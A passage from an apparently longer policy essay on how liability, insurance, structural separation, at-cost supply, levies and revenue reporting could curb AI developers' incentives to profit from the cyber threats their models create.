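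However strict the law is, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer could pay at most $100 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million, so k can't exceed 10% for this disaster.

Weil suggests requiring developers to carry insurance even before they release a model, since the Hugging Face attack came out of internal testing. But an insured developer pays a premium instead of the loss. If the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, both pay the same premium and neither gains by being careful. An insurer therefore has a reason to demand safety tests. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) thinks such demands, or the threat of losing cover, could push companies towards safer AI.

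Insurers may be unwilling to cover AI risks. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude these risks from corporate policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from a single AI provider's error. Fire insurance works because most houses don't burn down at the same time, whereas one fault in a popular model can affect thousands of customers at once. If each claim were for $40 million, 1,000 claims would total $40 billion, while CFi.CN puts worldwide cyber insurance premiums in 2025 at just under $15 billion.

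For risks that nobody will insure, Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases, in proportion to the disaster the developer risked. In the example above, $900 million of the expected yearly damage goes unpaid. If the developer's agents caused two minor break-ins a year, punitive damages of $450 million for each would cover that amount. But a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would make the damages ten times too high.

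Keith Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, suggests that a hosting provider and the user of a model could be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. This would help when the attacker has no money or has disappeared. Insurers that have compensated a victim may also sue the developer to get their money back, and they can afford a long case better than a small business can.

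### Keeping developers out of the security business

Structural separation would bar frontier developers from selling defences. Congress imposed a similar rule on banks in 1933, when the Glass-Steagall Act made them choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities. Congress repealed the main restrictions in 1999. The AI LEAD Act contains no such rule for AI developers.

Separation is difficult because customers use the same model for both purposes. Regulators could stop Anthropic from selling Claude Security, but a bank could still ask Claude to check its code, and Anthropic would earn the usual price per token. To reduce *a* to zero, regulators would have to stop customers from using general models for security, which would hurt the people the rule is meant to protect.

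A full ban would also be hardest on Microsoft and Google, which the critics mostly aren't thinking of. Both companies would have to sell their long-standing security businesses or give up frontier models, and regulators would need to exempt the repairs they make to their own browsers and operating systems.

Weaker forms of separation would be less disruptive. Developers could sell defences only through outside security firms, as OpenAI already does in part through its partner programme. In the earlier example, the developer sold $500 million of protection at a 40% margin, making a profit of $200 million. If outside firms made those sales and spent two-fifths of the money on the developer's models, the developer would receive $200 million and make a profit of $80 million. The liability share needed to cancel its gain would then fall from 2% to 0.8%. But if its models became part of everybody's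 security products, the developer could earn more than it did by selling directly.

A separate unit inside the company would leave the profit with the same shareholders. It could still help if the people who write system cards and public warnings had no bonuses tied to security sales. It could also keep partners' confidential plans away from the team that sells competing products, which would reassure vendors who now have to describe their products to Anthropic.

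| Rule | Yearly security profit in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No security sales | None, apart from general models that customers use for security | Removes a capable supplier |
| Sales only through outside firms | $80 million | The developer still earns more when fear increases sales |
| A separate unit | $200 million | The same owners collect the profit |

Even a full ban would hardly affect the decision to release a dangerous model, because general sales are much larger than security sales. It would make more difference to smaller decisions, such as what the company charges extra for.

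### Supplying defences at cost

A duty to supply defences at cost would set m to zero without removing the supplier. Jon Stokes proposed to The Blaze that developers supply selected defenders at or below cost, including with unreleased models, for as long as infrastructure needs strengthening. A law could limit the duty to hospitals, utilities and others whose failure would harm many people. Under a comparable American scheme for medicines, drug companies that want Medicaid to cover their outpatient drugs must sell them at a discount to qualifying hospitals and clinics. Governments could similarly make cheap defences for hospitals a condition of federal AI contracts.

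Somebody would have to decide what counts as cost. The developer will want to include part of the expense of training the model, while the hospital will want to pay only for the electricity and chips that its scan uses. If the definition is broad enough, a developer could satisfy the duty without lowering its prices.

A developer that earns no margin on defence could also invest less in it. In the worked example, protection worth $500 million costs $300 million to supply. If chips are scarce, the developer could use the same $300 million of computing for coding customers and earn a $200 million profit. If it made nothing from hospitals, it would have reason to give them slow service and little support, and less reason to improve the product. Stokes's proposal for prices below cost would make this worse, because the developer would lose money on every additional hospital.

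A regulator could reduce this problem by allowing a modest profit, as regulators do for electricity networks, and by requiring the same speed and support that paying customers get. Liability could also partly replace the profit motive. A developer that bears 10% of losses saves $100 million from a defence that prevents $1 billion of damage, even if it sells the defence at cost. A duty to supply at cost therefore works better alongside substantial liability than by itself.

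Equal access terms address unfair treatment rather than high prices. A developer would have to offer the same models at the same time and on the same terms to everyone who met published conditions, including its competitors, and an outside body would hear appeals. In a British precedent from 2005, BT promised the telecoms regulator Ofcom that its network arm would supply key services to rival phone companies on the same terms as to BT's own retail business. Such a rule would have stopped Anthropic from putting Mythos 5 into Claude Security before its partners could use the model. The main objection is that the conditions would have to stay strict to keep intruders out, and strict conditions favour large companies even if the developer applies them fairly.

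### A levy and public repair work

Developers could also pay others to make repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI together have revenue of about $118 billion a year, so a 0.5% levy would raise about $590 million. That would pay for almost 3,000 engineers at $200,000 each, or more than four for each of the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws. Unlike usage credits, the money could help maintainers hire staff or buy a competitor's tools.

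A levy avoids the problem of causation because nobody has to prove which model an attacker used. America's Superfund law of 1980 similarly taxed oil and chemical companies to help clean up toxic sites when the government couldn't make the polluter pay. But a developer that invests in safety would pay as much as a careless one with the same revenue, so a flat levy gives neither a reason to be more careful. It also misses open-weight developers with little revenue and foreign companies beyond the tax authority's reach.

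There is a case for a larger public role with or without a levy. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that Glasswing and Patch the Planet filled a gap left by cuts to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They think companies have some reasons to invest in defence, such as good publicity and the safety of software they depend on, but less reason than a government to protect the whole country. They also point out that many urgent repairs, such as patching fragile systems that must run continuously, have little to do with AI.

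Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds similarly told the White House in November that the country couldn't rely on individual companies. They asked for defensive AI tools sooner, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). Simply buying those tools from OpenAI and Anthropic would increase the two companies' security revenue.

A public flaw-finding service would ideally buy models from several developers, use them to search widely used code, and publish how many real flaws each model found and missed. Buyers could then compare products without relying on the sellers' claims. But governments use unpatched flaws for spying, so software maintainers would have little reason to trust a service run by an intelligence agency. The service would need to be separate from intelligence agencies and have a duty to report every serious flaw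 to the people who can fix it.

### Reporting security revenue

Separate reporting would not change any term in the formula, but it would let outsiders estimate a·m·S instead of guessing. A useful report would give revenue from security products and restricted models, security companies' spending on general models, and the actual cost of donated credits. Developers can't trace every bank's use of a general model, so the total would be approximate.

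American accounting rules already require listed companies to report on each main line of business, but generally only if managers treat it as a distinct segment and it is large, for example with at least 10% of revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 10% of revenue would be about $6.8 billion a year, so the company could earn billions from security without reporting the figure separately. A lower threshold for frontier developers would cost them little to comply with, although competitors would also learn from the figures.

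Disclosure can backfire, as the experiment with coins in a jar showed. But the advisers in that experiment disclosed only that they had a conflict of interest. Revenue figures would also show how large the conflict is, and regulators could use them to decide whether separation or price controls were worth imposing.

### The remedies compared

The table shows how far each remedy would reduce the four temptations described earlier. As in the worked example, liability for attacks doesn't discourage a developer from exaggerating the danger. Equal access and a flat levy would not reduce any of these temptations, although they address who gets protection and who pays for repairs.

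| Remedy | Creating a danger to sell protection | Exaggerating a danger | Charging for protection that could be built in | Overstating a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for the developer's own agents | Weaker | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Liability for customers' misuse | Weaker, if victims can prove causation | Untouched | Weaker | Untouched |
| Liability for defects and broken promises | Weaker | Untouched, or stronger if developers fear warning too little | Weaker | Weaker |
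| Ban on selling defences | Removed, though general sales still reward a release | Weaker | Removed | Removed for developers, but not for other sellers |
| Sales only through outside firms | Weaker | Slightly weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Supply at cost | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Equal access terms | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Flat levy for repairs | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
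| Public flaw-finding | Untouched | Weaker | Untouched | Weaker |
| Reporting security revenue | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
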